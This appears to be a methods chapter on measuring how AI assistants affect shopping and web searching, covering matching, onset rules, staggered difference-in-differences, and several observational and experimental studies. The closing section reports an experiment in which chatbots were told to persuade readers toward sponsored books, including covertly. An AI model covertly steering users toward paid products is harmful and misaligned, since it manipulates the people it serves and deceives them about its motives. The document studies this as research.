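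In their notation, $U_i$ stands for a user's traits, $R_{it}$ for what the user writes at turn $t$, $H_{it}$ for the conversation so far, $A_{it}$ for the assistant's next message, and $Y_i$ for the outcome:

$$U_i \rightarrow R_{it} \rightarrow H_{it} \rightarrow A_{it}, \qquad U_i \rightarrow Y_i.$$

The user's traits affect the outcome directly, and they also affect what the assistant writes. Matching on earlier purchases helps only as far as those purchases predict what the user will ask for.

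It therefore matters which effect a study is after. Fresh and Shin distinguish several, of which three matter most here:

- **Access:** $E[Y_i(z) - Y_i(z')]$, where $z$ means having the assistant and $z'$ means not having it.
- **Policy:** $E[Y_i(\pi) - Y_i(\pi')]$, where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are two rules for turning the conversation so far into a reply. A policy includes the model, its hidden instructions and its settings.
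- **Message:** $E[Y_i(H_{it}, a_t) - Y_i(H_{it}, a'_t)]$, where $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are two replies that could follow the same conversation.

Studies of adopters examine the effect of taking up access to an assistant. Comparing two assistants that lean differently examines the effect of a policy, and comparing a named product with an unnamed one examines the effect of a message. Randomly assigning access or policy is enough to estimate the first two effects, but not the effect of a message in the middle of a conversation, because the user has already shaped the conversation that led to it. With most assistants the user writes first, so even the opening reply has this problem.

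Users in a log were not randomly assigned, so a study that sorts them by their conversations faces selection both in who took up the assistant and in what they asked it. Defining exposure by the date of first use, or by the assistant's lean as measured on other accounts, avoids the second kind of selection.

There may be a better way to study messages, although only the company could use it. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get answers that name different brands. If the company has kept everything the model received, including any stored memory of the customer, it can run the same input through the same model a hundred times and count how often each brand comes up. This estimates the probability that the assistant would name a given brand to that customer, which is a propensity score the company doesn't have to infer from past behaviour. Among customers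 with the same probability, chance decides who saw the name.

Fresh and Shin also assume a stable policy, one that does not change with earlier conversations or with what other users say. Updates and memory both make this assumption less plausible over a study lasting months. The log should at least record which version answered on which date.

### Finding and joining the logs

The study needs a record of choices that exists whether or not someone uses the assistant. Chat transcripts cannot provide this because they begin only when a person starts using the assistant, and non-adopters have no transcripts. On campus, the same tills recorded both the food and who stood next to whom, whereas with an assistant, different companies often hold the chats and the records of choices.

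A shop that runs its own assistant has records of both conversations and purchases. The travel company in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) also has both, and it records chats, searches and purchases on a single timeline. The company behind a general chatbot has the conversations but sees few of the purchases its users make elsewhere.

Outsiders can use browsing panels, whose members let a company or research team record their web use. Padilla and colleagues used a commercial panel of over a million people run by the measurement company Comscore. Its data show that someone visited ChatGPT's website but not what they asked. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same project as Firullo's figures, also uses data from people recruited to install a browser extension that saves whole pages, including chatbot conversations. The extension provides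 both logs at once, but for only 308 people so far. Each person keeps it for three months, which leaves little room for long "before" and "after" periods, and about half the panel already used chatbots.

The supermarket's own log, the easiest case to work through, links purchases to chats by loyalty-card number. The design compares people who have adopted the assistant with people who have not yet adopted it.

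### Deciding when use began

An onset rule uses a person's visits to set the date they started using the assistant. Opening it once by accident should perhaps not count as adopting it, so researchers often require repeated use. Padilla and colleagues required at least one visit to a chatbot in each of three consecutive weeks and dated onset to the first of those weeks. The campus rule similarly required ten joint purchases and dated onset to the first.

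Both rules select people by what they did after onset. Suppose the supermarket's assistant has no effect, and a hundred customers try it in March. Fifty are trying to spend less. Their store-brand share would have risen by 8 points anyway, and they keep returning to the assistant for cheap recipes. The other fifty would have gained 2 points anyway, and they lose interest after a week. The average gain across all hundred is 5 points. If the comparison group also gains 5, a study of everyone who tried the assistant correctly finds no effect. A study that requires three consecutive weeks of use keeps only the first fifty and reports an effect of 8 − 5 = 3 points.

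The rule also selects people who are simply online a lot. Padilla and colleagues tried several versions of theirs:

| Weeks of consecutive use required | Adopters | Average web requests per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,056 | 3,577 |
| 3 (their main rule) | 2,041 | 4,325 |
| 4 | 1,309 | 4,809 |
| 5 | 922 | 5,494 |

The average in the wider sample of 74,940 regularly active panel members was 1,688. Comparing only people who eventually pass the same test removes much of this difference in level. It still leaves a bump at the start of adoption, because adopters must be at their computers during the three qualifying weeks, while people who have not yet adopted may be on holiday. In those weeks, adopters' requests to email, shopping and news sites rose by about 148 a week, from a base of 649. The 95% interval just includes zero, but Padilla and colleagues attribute the rise to the rule itself.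 Researchers using the same rule in a supermarket study could easily mistake such a bump for extra shopping caused by the assistant.

Epidemiologists call the qualifying stretch immortal time, because nobody who qualifies can have died during it. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, give the example of comparing lung cancer patients who have surgery within six months of diagnosis with patients who have none. A patient who dies in month two while waiting for an operation counts towards the group without surgery, so surgery looks better than it is. The paper also cites a study of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which the analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that the treated patients had the bad outcome at a 44% lower rate. An analysis that lined up the starting dates properly gave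 1.12, with an interval that included 1, or no effect.

In the campus study, people with healthy partners and people with unhealthy ones had to meet the same criterion for inclusion, so much of this bias should cancel. Some may remain, because a student who dislikes a new friend's taste for burgers might stop eating with them after three lunches and never enter the study, while one who develops the same taste stays and counts as evidence of influence.

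The simplest remedy is to date onset to the first use and keep everyone, including people who soon stop. This estimates the effect of trying the assistant, which will usually be smaller than the effect of using it regularly. To estimate the effect of regular use, the researcher can count outcomes only after the three weeks end and require comparison users to have been active in the same three weeks. That removes the artificial bump, but people who kept using the assistant may still differ from those who stopped.

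Hansford and colleagues describe a more elaborate remedy called clone-censor-weight. Because nobody can tell at first use who will continue, the researcher enters each person twice, once under "keeps using it" and once under "stops", and ends each copy's record when the person's behaviour no longer fits that label. The researcher then gives the remaining copies extra weight to stand in for similar people whose records ended. This works only if the log records why people stopped, which usage logs often don't.

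The design requires a period without prior use before onset, which in the campus study was six months without a regular eating partner. The supermarket can check whether a customer has used its own assistant, but not whether they have been asking ChatGPT for recipes. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults said in February 2026 that they use chatbots, as did 66% of those under 30. The overall figure was 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. For many customers, then, the study would measure the effect of adding the shop's assistant to the ones they already use.

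### Pairing the customers

The researcher next describes each customer using only records from before onset: store-brand share, weekly spending, orders per month, household size, coupon use, and perhaps how quickly the customer tried earlier features of the app. The description must exclude the number of chats and their topics, because they are part of the exposure.

Activity in the last few days before onset may be a poor basis for matching, because people often turn to an assistant when they are already looking for something. On the travel platform, users searched before the chat began in 43% of the shopping journeys that included a chat, and the chat came before any searching in only 15%. Matching on a short burst of searching would pair such a user with someone who searches that much all year. Ending the covariate period two or three weeks before onset reduces this risk.

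A model then estimates each customer's propensity score. The researcher pairs someone who started in March with someone who was shopping at the same branch in March, had not started, and had a similar score. The researcher gives the comparison customer the adopter's starting date. The researcher can choose from everyone who hasn't started by March, and end the pair's follow-up if the comparison customer starts later. Choosing only people who never adopt would again use later data to form the groups, because nobody could have known in March who they would be.

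The researcher checks balance before looking at the outcomes. If any standardised mean difference is above 0.1, the researcher changes the matching and checks again. It also helps to compare the groups on a variable that was not used in the matching, such as the share of orders placed late at night. If the groups differ on that, they may well differ on things the log does not contain.

### Four pairs worked through

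For each pair, the researcher subtracts the comparison customer's change from the adopter's change. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Pair | Adopter's store-brand share | Comparison customer's share | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% → 41% (+11) | 31% → 35% (+4) | 7 points |
| 2 | 12% → 17% (+5) | 13% → 16% (+3) | 2 points |
| 3 | 45% → 47% (+2) | 44% → 47% (+3) | −1 point |
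| 4 | 22% → 30% (+8) | 21% → 25% (+4) | 4 points |

The estimated effect is the average of the last column, (7 + 2 − 1 + 4)/4 = 3 points. Its standard error depends on how much the four differences vary around that average:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{4^2 + (-1)^2 + (-4)^2 + 1^2}{3}} \approx 3.4, \qquad SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 1.7.$$

With only four pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.4 to 8.4 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. The coin-toss reasoning behind McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. If the assistant had no effect and chance decided who used it, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Of the 16 equally likely combinations of signs, 4 produce an average at least 3 points from zero, so the p-value is 0.25. With four pairs, the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125, however large the effect.

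Four hundred pairs with the same average and spread would shrink the standard error to about 0.17. The supermarket could then be confident that adopters' store-brand share had risen more than their matches' share. More pairs would not rule out the possibility that adopters began trying to save money in the same month they began chatting with the assistant. The 3-point estimate also would not show which suggestions mattered, or apply to customers who had no match.

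The standard error must account for the pairing. An ordinary regression on the 16 percentages in the table gives the same 3 points, but if it treats all 16 as unrelated, the standard error is about 13.5. That is too large because the regression counts permanent differences between customers as noise, although the subtraction has already removed them. These differences are large, since one customer buys 12% store brands and another buys 45%. The standard error can also be too small. If the researcher enters a separate row for each customer in each of the 26 weeks before and 26 weeks after onset, four pairs become 416 rows, and a regression that treats the rows as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. Calculating one difference per pair avoids both mistakes, as does clustering the standard errors by pair if there are many more than four pairs. If the same comparison customer serves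 in several pairs, those pairs belong in one cluster.

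## What happens to web searching after people adopt a chatbot?

Three research teams have used browsing records from Comscore's US panel to study how people's web searching changes after they start using a chatbot. Searching suits this kind of study because a browsing panel records visits to Google and ChatGPT from the same computer, so researchers can measure searching both before and after a person adopts the chatbot. The campus study paired individuals, but these studies mostly compare people who started at different times.

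To see how adopting a chatbot changes web searching, we need to compare how many searches people make with how many they would have made without the chatbot. The share of chatbot users who still use a search engine doesn't measure this change. According to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*, the analytics firm Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users also visited Google in September 2025. That figure includes someone who now takes most questions to ChatGPT but looked up a shop's opening hours on Google once that month.

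### Why people who have already started make bad comparisons

People take up a chatbot in different weeks, which economists call staggered adoption. The regression described earlier, with constants for each person and period, can give badly wrong estimates in this case, although it works with two groups and two periods.

Suppose three groups of equal size start using a chatbot in different months. Without it, each group's weekly searches would rise by 1 each month. The chatbot reduces weekly searches by 2 in the first month of use and by 8 in the second, as people learn what it can do.

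| Weekly searches (invented figures) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, starts in month 2 | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| Group B, starts in month 3 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Group C, starts in month 4 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

Between months 2 and 3, group B's searches fell by 1 and group C's rose by 1. Comparing B with C gives −1 − 1 = −2, which is correct. But group A's searches fell by 5 in the same month, because its members were still learning to use the chatbot. Comparing B with A gives −1 − (−5) = +4, as if the chatbot had made group B search more.

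The regression mixes both comparisons. On these nine figures its coefficient is −2, although the average effect over the three group-months of use is (−2 − 8 − 2)/3 = −4. The regression gives no weight to group A's fall of 8. If the researcher drops group C, the coefficient becomes +1, even though the chatbot reduced searching in every group and every month of use.

In 2021 the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a solution, which is to compare new starters only with not-yet-adopters. This is the effect $ATT_{g,t}$ from earlier, where $g$ is the starting week and $t$ a later week. For group A in month 3, it gives (34 − 40) − (32 − 30) = −8, as it should. The researcher then averages the effects by time since onset, $e$:

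$$ATT(e) = \sum_g w_{g,e}\,ATT_{g,g+e},$$

where $w_{g,e}$ is the share of group $g$ among the people observed $e$ periods after starting. In the example this gives −2 for the first month of use and −8 for the second.

The −8 comes from group A alone, compared with group C alone. Long-run estimates in real studies also rest on few people.

### Fewer searches after five months

Padilla and colleagues, whose paper is forthcoming in *Management Science*, applied this estimator to 2,041 people who started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. Most chatbots at the time answered from their training data without searching the web. The researchers followed everyone's browsing for 52 weeks and used people who started after that period only as comparisons. They left out people who never started. This makes sense because adopters averaged 32.7 searches a week before they started,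 compared with 7.9 across the wider panel, and groups that differ so much in level may well differ in trend too.

In the first three weeks, adopters made 18.4 more searches a week than expected. Over weeks 3 to 19, the estimated difference was close to zero. Over weeks 20 to 47, they made an estimated 7.1 fewer searches a week than expected, a fall of 21.7%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 14 fewer searches a week, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large.

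The early rise in searches is partly the bump created by the onset rule, described earlier. Padilla and colleagues measured general activity by visits to email, shopping and news sites, which a chatbot should not affect much. Those visits rose by about 23% and searches by 56%, so more time at the computer may not explain the whole rise in searches. People may search more while they are trying out a chatbot, or they may try one when they have more to look up than usual.

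The activity measure is less helpful for the later fall in searches. Padilla and colleagues conclude that adoption did not affect these visits, but their estimate of the effect in weeks 20 to 47 is −778 visits a week, from an average of 649, with a standard error of 825. That is compatible with general activity either collapsing or more than doubling. Without adjustment for these visits, the estimated fall in searches is 9.7 a week instead of 7.1.

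A better test might be whether the fall is limited to searches that a chatbot could replace. A chatbot in 2023 could explain how to remove a stain, but it offered no links, so it was of little use to someone who typed "reddit" into Google to get to Reddit.

| Kind of search | Weekly average before onset | Change in weeks 20–47 (standard error) | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −7.1 (3.5) | −22% |
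| With a question word | 3.8 | −1.26 (0.47) | −33% |
| Long | 6.6 | −2.47 (0.80) | −37% |
| Short | 5.0 | −1.47 (0.67) | −29% |
| Name of a website only | 0.8 | −0.24 (0.16) | −30% |

Searches for a website's name fell by an estimated 30%, about as much as the other kinds. Padilla and colleagues report that these searches did not decline, because the estimate is not statistically significant, but they are rare, so the estimate is imprecise. The data do not show that adopters gave up only the searches a chatbot could replace. A general loss of interest in searching would produce much the same table.

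The average fall of 7.1 searches a week also combines quite different responses from people who started at different times, although the estimates for separate groups are noisy. People who started around the time Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to everyone, in spring 2023, made 18.8 fewer searches a week in the long run. Their Google searches did not change (+0.2, standard error 2.7), so nearly all of the fall must have been on other search engines, presumably Bing. People who started in the weeks just before the opening showed no fall in total searches (+0.1, standard error 6.4).

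Smaller websites lost visits. Padilla and colleagues ranked all sites by traffic and divided them into four groups, each with an equal share of total traffic. The top group had 7 sites and the bottom group had more than 4.5 million. Requests to sites in the bottom group fell by 42% in weeks 20 to 47, while the other three groups showed no significant change. Clicks from search results to the least-visited sites fell by about 21%, though this drop was significant only at the 10% level. This fits the idea that small sites depend on people finding them through search engines.

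Padilla and colleagues argue that selection is unlikely to explain the delay. Anything that led people to adopt a chatbot and also reduced their searching would have had to leave their searches unchanged for about five months and then cut them sharply. This argument counts against the simplest kinds of selection, such as adopting a chatbot in the same week as starting a job that involves less research. It is less convincing for a student who adopts one at the start of a busy year and stops searching when the year ends.

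They also ran a placebo test, giving every adopter a random starting week and repeating the analysis 100 times. The estimates clustered around zero, so the fall does not come from general trends over the calendar year. But random starting weeks also break any link between when people adopt and why, so the test would give the same result whether or not selection produced the fall.

### A rise that does not last

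Gholami and colleagues studied people who started somewhat later, and emphasised the early rise in searches. According to Search Engine Journal, their sample was 4,394 desktop users who began using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Searches rose briefly around adoption and then declined. The researchers call these estimates noisy and do not claim a lasting reduction. They did find a lasting rise in how many different websites people visited each week, and suggest that chatbots may complement search engines.

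The browser-extension data show a similar pattern. Among chatbot users, browsing sessions that included both a chatbot and a search engine covered an average of 20.8 sites, compared with 17.1 for sessions with a search engine alone. This is weak evidence about cause, because someone planning a holiday may visit many sites and use every tool available, and a longer session leaves more time to use both. Only about 8% of chatbot users' sessions included a chatbot.

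The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found an early rise in searching, and Padilla and colleagues found a clear fall only after about 20 weeks. People could also visit more different websites while making fewer visits to small ones. For example, someone who used to visit two small sites ten times each could now visit five small sites once each.

### Two designs on one panel

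*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports both patterns in the same households. The study followed 45,386 households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was introducing ChatGPT Search, which lets ChatGPT search the web. OpenAI opened the feature to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to everyone with a free account on 16 December, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025.

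Their first design follows Padilla and colleagues and covers 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly. The second uses the February opening. It compares 945 households that had used ChatGPT only without an account, and so gained Search on that date, with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. The researchers take the gap between the two groups in each of the 25 weeks after the opening, subtract the gap in the week before it, and average the results. Both designs weight households to match the US population by age and income.

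The table below shows the main results from the November version of the paper. The last column gives the p-value of a pre-trend test. This is the probability of seeing gaps at least as large as those observed in the weeks before onset if the groups had been moving in parallel, so a low value suggests that they were not.

| Comparison | Change in weekly searches (standard error) | Pre-trend p-value |
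|---|---|---|
| **First design: starting regular use** | | |
| All adopters, weeks 0–3 | +8.84 (1.94) | 0.295 |
| All adopters, weeks 20–30 | −13.80 (4.64) | 0.295 |
| Started before 5 February, weeks 4–19 | −0.52 (2.87) | 0.280 |
| Started on or after 5 February, weeks 4–19 | −14.78 (4.55) | 0.291 |
| Later minus earlier starters, weeks 4–19 | −13.01 (3.91) | **0.023** |
| **Second design: gaining Search** | | |
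| All households | 0.00 (1.88) | 0.248 |
| Light searchers | −3.71 (1.35) | 0.293 |
| Heavy searchers | +2.88 (3.20) | 0.405 |

In the first design, searches rise at onset and then fall by 39% of their earlier average of 35.3 a week. This is nearly twice the percentage that Padilla and colleagues found two years earlier, but the intervals overlap widely, so it is not clear that the effect has grown. A change in which households are observed does not fully explain the shift from a rise to a fall. Households that started before February account for most of the long-run data, and the estimates for these households alone go from +12.98 to −0.52 to −13.72.

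However, the comparison group for those long-run estimates is small. Near the end of the data, the only households that have not yet adopted a chatbot are the 45 in the last group to start. If those households were unusual in early summer, every long-run estimate that relies on them would be affected.

Shi and colleagues also compared households that started using ChatGPT before 5 February with those that started after. The later starters could use ChatGPT Search from their first week without an account, and their web searches fell much sooner. This could mean that ChatGPT replaces more searches once it can look things up.

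This result is hard to trust because it failed the pre-trend test. If the two groups had followed the same trend before onset, gaps this large would appear only about 2% of the time. Earlier and later starters were probably already changing in different ways before they adopted ChatGPT. The comparison also depends on some starting weeks with only five households. The researchers chose the estimator after trying alternatives, and they call the result exploratory.

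The difference between later and earlier starters also depends on who remains in the data. Shi and colleagues had estimates for 597 later starters in the first week, but only 54 by week 19. When they used only those 54 throughout, the difference over weeks 0 to 19 shrank from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5 (standard error 4.4), so the remaining difference could be due to chance.

### When OpenAI chose the date

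The second design has an advantage because households could not choose when OpenAI opened Search in February, whereas they might start using ChatGPT in the week their coursework becomes difficult. Across all 945 households, the estimated average change in searches was about zero. The 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +3.7 searches a week, so a moderate fall is still possible.

The researchers then divided households at 18.5 searches a week, the median of the ChatGPT group. Light searchers made 3.71 (36%) fewer searches a week after the opening, and heavy searchers showed no clear change. The difference between the two is statistically significant (p = 0.038), but Shi and colleagues chose this split after comparing alternatives. The p-value isn't adjusted for that, so it overstates the evidence.

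They suggest that light and heavy searchers look for different things. Before February, light searchers' clicks went more often to online tools, such as a maths solver, and heavy searchers' clicks went more often to social media. ChatGPT can do a calculation, but it can't replace a YouTube video. After the opening, clicks from search engines to online tools fell by about 46% across the full sample, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level. With an alternative estimator, no category showed a clear change.

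The fall is also oddly large compared with the measured rise in ChatGPT use. Light searchers had only 0.109 more ChatGPT sessions a week after February. If those extra sessions caused the whole fall, each one replaced about 34 searches. The true ratio must be lower, partly because people could now look things up in conversations they would have had anyway. The session count also misses a lot of use without an account. Only 348 households in the whole panel have a recorded conversation without an account, although 945 qualified for the study as users without one. So the data do not show whether ChatGPT use rose enough to explain the fall in searches.

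### What the two designs say about selection

Searches fell sharply when households chose the date (−13.80) and did not change when OpenAI chose it (0.00). The two designs measure different exposures, so the gap between these estimates is not a measure of selection and does not show that households' reasons for adopting ChatGPT caused the fall.

The first estimate measures what happens when people begin using ChatGPT regularly. The second measures what happens when people who already use it, often only occasionally, gain access to Search. If ChatGPT replaces searches mainly by answering from its training data, then starting to use it would greatly reduce searching and adding Search would change little, so both estimates could be right without any selection. But both could also be right if ChatGPT replaced no searches, because people might adopt it during a burst of work and search less when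 the work ends, whether or not they use a chatbot.

The second design is also open to selection because, although OpenAI chose the date, each household had chosen ChatGPT or Gemini. If Gemini users' searching would have changed differently from ChatGPT users' in those months anyway, perhaps because they use more of Google's products, the estimate is wrong. Gemini households also stay in the comparison group if they start using ChatGPT after February, which could hide part of an effect. Measuring selection would require estimating the effect of the same exposure twice, once where people chose it and once where they did not.

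### How the answer moved with the comparison

According to Search Engine Journal, the main finding in the July 2026 version of the paper was instead that searches fell 9.4% after households gained ChatGPT Search. The estimated fall was 4.9% with another comparison group. By November, the estimate for all households in the access design was zero.

| Version | Households that gained Search | Comparison group | Change in weekly searches |
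|---|---|---|---|
| July | Subscribers, free account holders and people without an account | Households with no earlier use of ChatGPT or Claude | −9.4% (−3.14) |
| July | Free account holders, in December | ChatGPT users without an account | −4.9% |
| November | People without an account, in February | Gemini users | 0.00 |

The 9.4% figure compares households that already used ChatGPT with households that had not. Some of the ChatGPT users had probably started only a few months earlier. If searches keep falling for months after people start, as the first design suggests, these households would have searched less that winter even if OpenAI had never launched Search. The comparison households were not going through the same change. A pre-trend test did not detect a problem (p = 0.161), but such tests can miss a gradual drift.

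The 4.9% figure compares two groups of ChatGPT users, which removes some of this difference. Shi and colleagues took the smaller estimate as a sign that comparisons with non-users may retain some selection. The estimate may also be smaller because the comparison households gained Search themselves on 5 February, just over seven weeks after the account holders did, and the analysis continued well beyond that date. For most of the period, both groups therefore had Search, so the comparison repeats the mistake of comparing group B with group A in the earlier example. If Search reduced searching in both groups, the difference between them would understate its effect. The same problem affects the reported fall of 8.2% after 20 weeks, because the comparison households had by then had Search for about three months.

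The November design avoids this problem by using households that, before the opening, had used another assistant but not ChatGPT. It also drops account holders and subscribers, so the new comparison group is not the only reason the estimate changed. The new estimate is much less precise because it is based on 429 comparison households, compared with more than 32,000 for the 9.4% figure. Its interval still includes the July estimate, a fall of 3.14 searches a week.

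## Do people act on what an assistant recommends?

Someone who adopts a chatbot may search less and still buy what they would have bought without it. Finding out whether people act on recommendations requires knowing what the assistant said, which Comscore's browsing records don't show.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, used a panel in two English-speaking markets whose members had agreed to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant named a brand, such as Garmin for a running watch, they checked whether the user went on to search Google for it, visit its website or open a page about it at a retailer. They then compared brands the assistant had named with brands it had not, one of the four comparisons described earlier.

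Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells companies tools for tracking how assistants present their brands, so their employer benefits if recommendations turn out to affect what users do. They report confidence intervals but withhold the number of people in the study as commercially sensitive.

### Comparing users with their own earlier weeks

Let $Y_{irb}$ equal 1 if user $i$ visited the website of brand $b$ at least once in a given week, and let $T$ be the moment when answer $r$ named that brand. The estimate is

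$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,r,b}\Big[Y_{irb}(T,\,T+7) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k \in \{14,21,28\}} Y_{irb}(T-k,\,T-k+7)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations of user, answer and brand. In words, it is the share of users who visited in the seven days after the answer, minus the average share in weeks that started 14, 21 and 28 days before it. The earlier weeks are placebo windows. They stand in for what the same person would have done in a week without the answer.

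Subtracting users' behavior before the answer from their behavior after it removes the effect of steady habits, but not of anything else that changed that week, because there is no comparison group yet.

Across all mentions, visits to a brand's own site rose by 2.37 percentage points, searches for the brand by 2.08, and visits to retailer pages by 0.52. But own-site visits were already 1.68 points above the baseline in the three days before the answer, and the mention could not have caused that earlier increase.

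Many of the mentions were of brands the person was already using, as in "your Netflix download". Someone whose download fails might visit Netflix's site, ask ChatGPT for help, and then go back to the site. After allowing for the earlier rise and for visits to similar brands, Iannelli and Ai estimate that the mention might have caused about 0.5 of the 2.37 points.

### Recommendations to people who had not been looking

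The researchers therefore narrowed the question. They used a small language model to separate recommendations from passing mentions, and kept only users who had no recorded contact with the brand in the week before the assistant's answer, whether through a search, the brand's own site or a retailer's page.

| Within a week | Baseline | After a recommendation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
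| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 (3.1 to 5.5) |
| Visited its own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 (1.4 to 3.5) |
| Opened its page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |

An event study of this group shows no visits in the week before the answer and then a jump. The zeros are uninformative because the researchers removed everyone who had visited that week. The same pattern would appear for any brand and date if the sample were limited to people who had no contact with the brand in the previous week, because some of them would return to their usual habits. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge this and rely on the earlier placebo windows instead.

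One of the paper's robustness checks seems to have the same problem. The paper reports that the effect "strengthens" to +5.4, +4.5 and +1.0 points among people with no contact for 28 days, but all three placebo windows lie inside those 28 days. Unless the researchers moved the windows further back, the baseline for this group is also zero by construction. The "effect" is then just the share of people who acted, and someone who looks at a brand's site every two months would count as evidence of influence. The share who acted is lower than in the main group (5.4% searched for the brand, against 7.2%).

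A comparison within the same answer is much better evidence. If an assistant recommends Garmin and doesn't mention Suunto, researchers can compare how much the same user's contact with each brand changed. The user, the day and the interest in watches are the same for both brands, and the researchers included only cases where the user had no recent contact with either.

| Change in points | Recommended brand | Unnamed brands in the same category | Difference |
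|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | +4.4 | +0.6 | 3.8 |
| Visited its own site | +2.7 | +0.3 | 2.4 |
| Opened its page at a retailer | +0.8 | +0.3 | 0.5 |

The recommended-brand figures differ slightly from the ones above because this comparison includes only brands with recorded rivals. It adds the missing second subtraction, so the last column is a difference-in-differences estimate that compares brands rather than people. General busyness or a sudden wish for a watch should raise the figures in both columns. A return to usual habits should too, although recommended brands are somewhat more popular to begin with and may rebound a little more. For retailer pages, the evidence is weak because the intervals around the two changes overlap.

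Passing mentions to people with no recent contact had less than half the effect of recommendations (+1.8, +1.1 and +0.3). That might be because recommendations are more persuasive. It might also be because people who get recommendations have usually asked for them, for example by asking which watch to buy, and so were already shopping.

### Why ChatGPT's recommendations seemed to work better

When split by assistant, the study's same estimates suggest that people are about four times as responsive to ChatGPT as to Gemini, which is an example of selection.

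| Change in points after a recommendation | ChatGPT | Gemini | ChatGPT minus Gemini, among people who use both (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | +6.6 | +1.5 | −0.9 (−3.6 to 1.9) |
| Visited its own site | +3.8 | +0.9 | +2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) |
| Opened its page at a retailer | +1.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 (−0.6 to 1.2) |

Among people who use both assistants, none of the gaps between ChatGPT and Gemini is statistically significant, and the gap of about 5 points in searches disappears. ChatGPT's users seem more inclined to leave the chat and look things up. About 21% of them clicked a link out of the assistant, compared with 9.5% of Gemini's users. In April 2026, a training problem made ChatGPT bring up fantasy creatures in unrelated conversations, which allowed a test that didn't involve products. ChatGPT's users were 3.2 times as likely as Gemini's to search for a creature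 their assistant had mentioned.

The case is less complete for visits to a brand's own site, where the gap only shrinks from 2.9 points to 2.2 and the interval includes the original gap. Comparing people with themselves would also not help if they used ChatGPT for shopping and Gemini for work email.

Scrunch's *The prompt-to-purchase pipeline*, a marketing post about the research, says that "ChatGPT recommendations move the funnel significantly more than Gemini", then says that the gap is mostly due to differences in who uses each. It also reports larger effects for recommendations (+6.0, +4.0 and +1.7) than the paper does, and says that brands named first gain far more searches than brands named last. The paper found no such pattern across all mentions. Outsiders cannot tell why the two accounts differ without the data or the sample sizes.

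### An intention the log does not contain

A runner hears from a colleague that a Garmin watch lasted through an ultramarathon. That evening she asks ChatGPT for a watch with long battery life, ChatGPT recommends a Garmin, and she searches for it. Her usage log contains no earlier contact with the brand and no sign of interest in its rivals. She looks like a clear case of influence, but she would have searched for Garmin that evening anyway.

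Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that they cannot rule this out without randomisation, but they narrow it somewhat. The estimates hardly change when they leave out people who had looked at any brand in the category during the previous week (+4.3, +2.9 and +0.8), and fall only a little when the user had not named the brand first (+3.4, +2.2 and +0.7). The runner would pass both filters because she had done no browsing and never typed "Garmin", even though her request already pointed to that brand.

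A follow-up on individual products makes coincidence a less likely explanation. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) looked at twenty large online retailers and at people who had not visited the store in the past week. After answers that named a specific product at the store, 2.07% of users opened that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. On days when these users opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer. The match fell to 1.5% when the researchers replaced that answer with one someone else had received about the same store and category. They chose this group after seeing first results, which is a reason for caution, but a separate five-month period gave nearly the same figures (42% and 1.2%).

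Half of the first store visits after such an answer came within 19 minutes, and only 8% of the matched products had come up earlier in the user's own messages. It seems very likely that most of these people got the product's name from the assistant. It is harder to say whether they would have reached the same page anyway. The swapped answer responded to a different request, and if only three watches have 30 hours of GPS, a web search for that feature would also lead to one of them. Another comparison used moments when the same person was equally active online but received no answer naming a store. Visits to the product did not rise around those moments, but people may not have been shopping for a watch then.

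The proper test is to randomise which of several suitable products the assistant names, as Iannelli and Ai suggest. Neither of their studies has data on purchases.

### Randomising what the assistant promotes

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came close to that test. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored". Because these books had no special connection to what the reader asked for, about 20% of readers would choose one without any influence.

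| How the site promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral description | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Putting a book first in the chat had a small effect, while arguing for it had a very large one. The chatbots, which ran on five models, praised the sponsored books and described the others flatly or with warnings. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. However, they ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so participants were not randomly assigned to see labels, which makes that comparison a little weaker than the rest.

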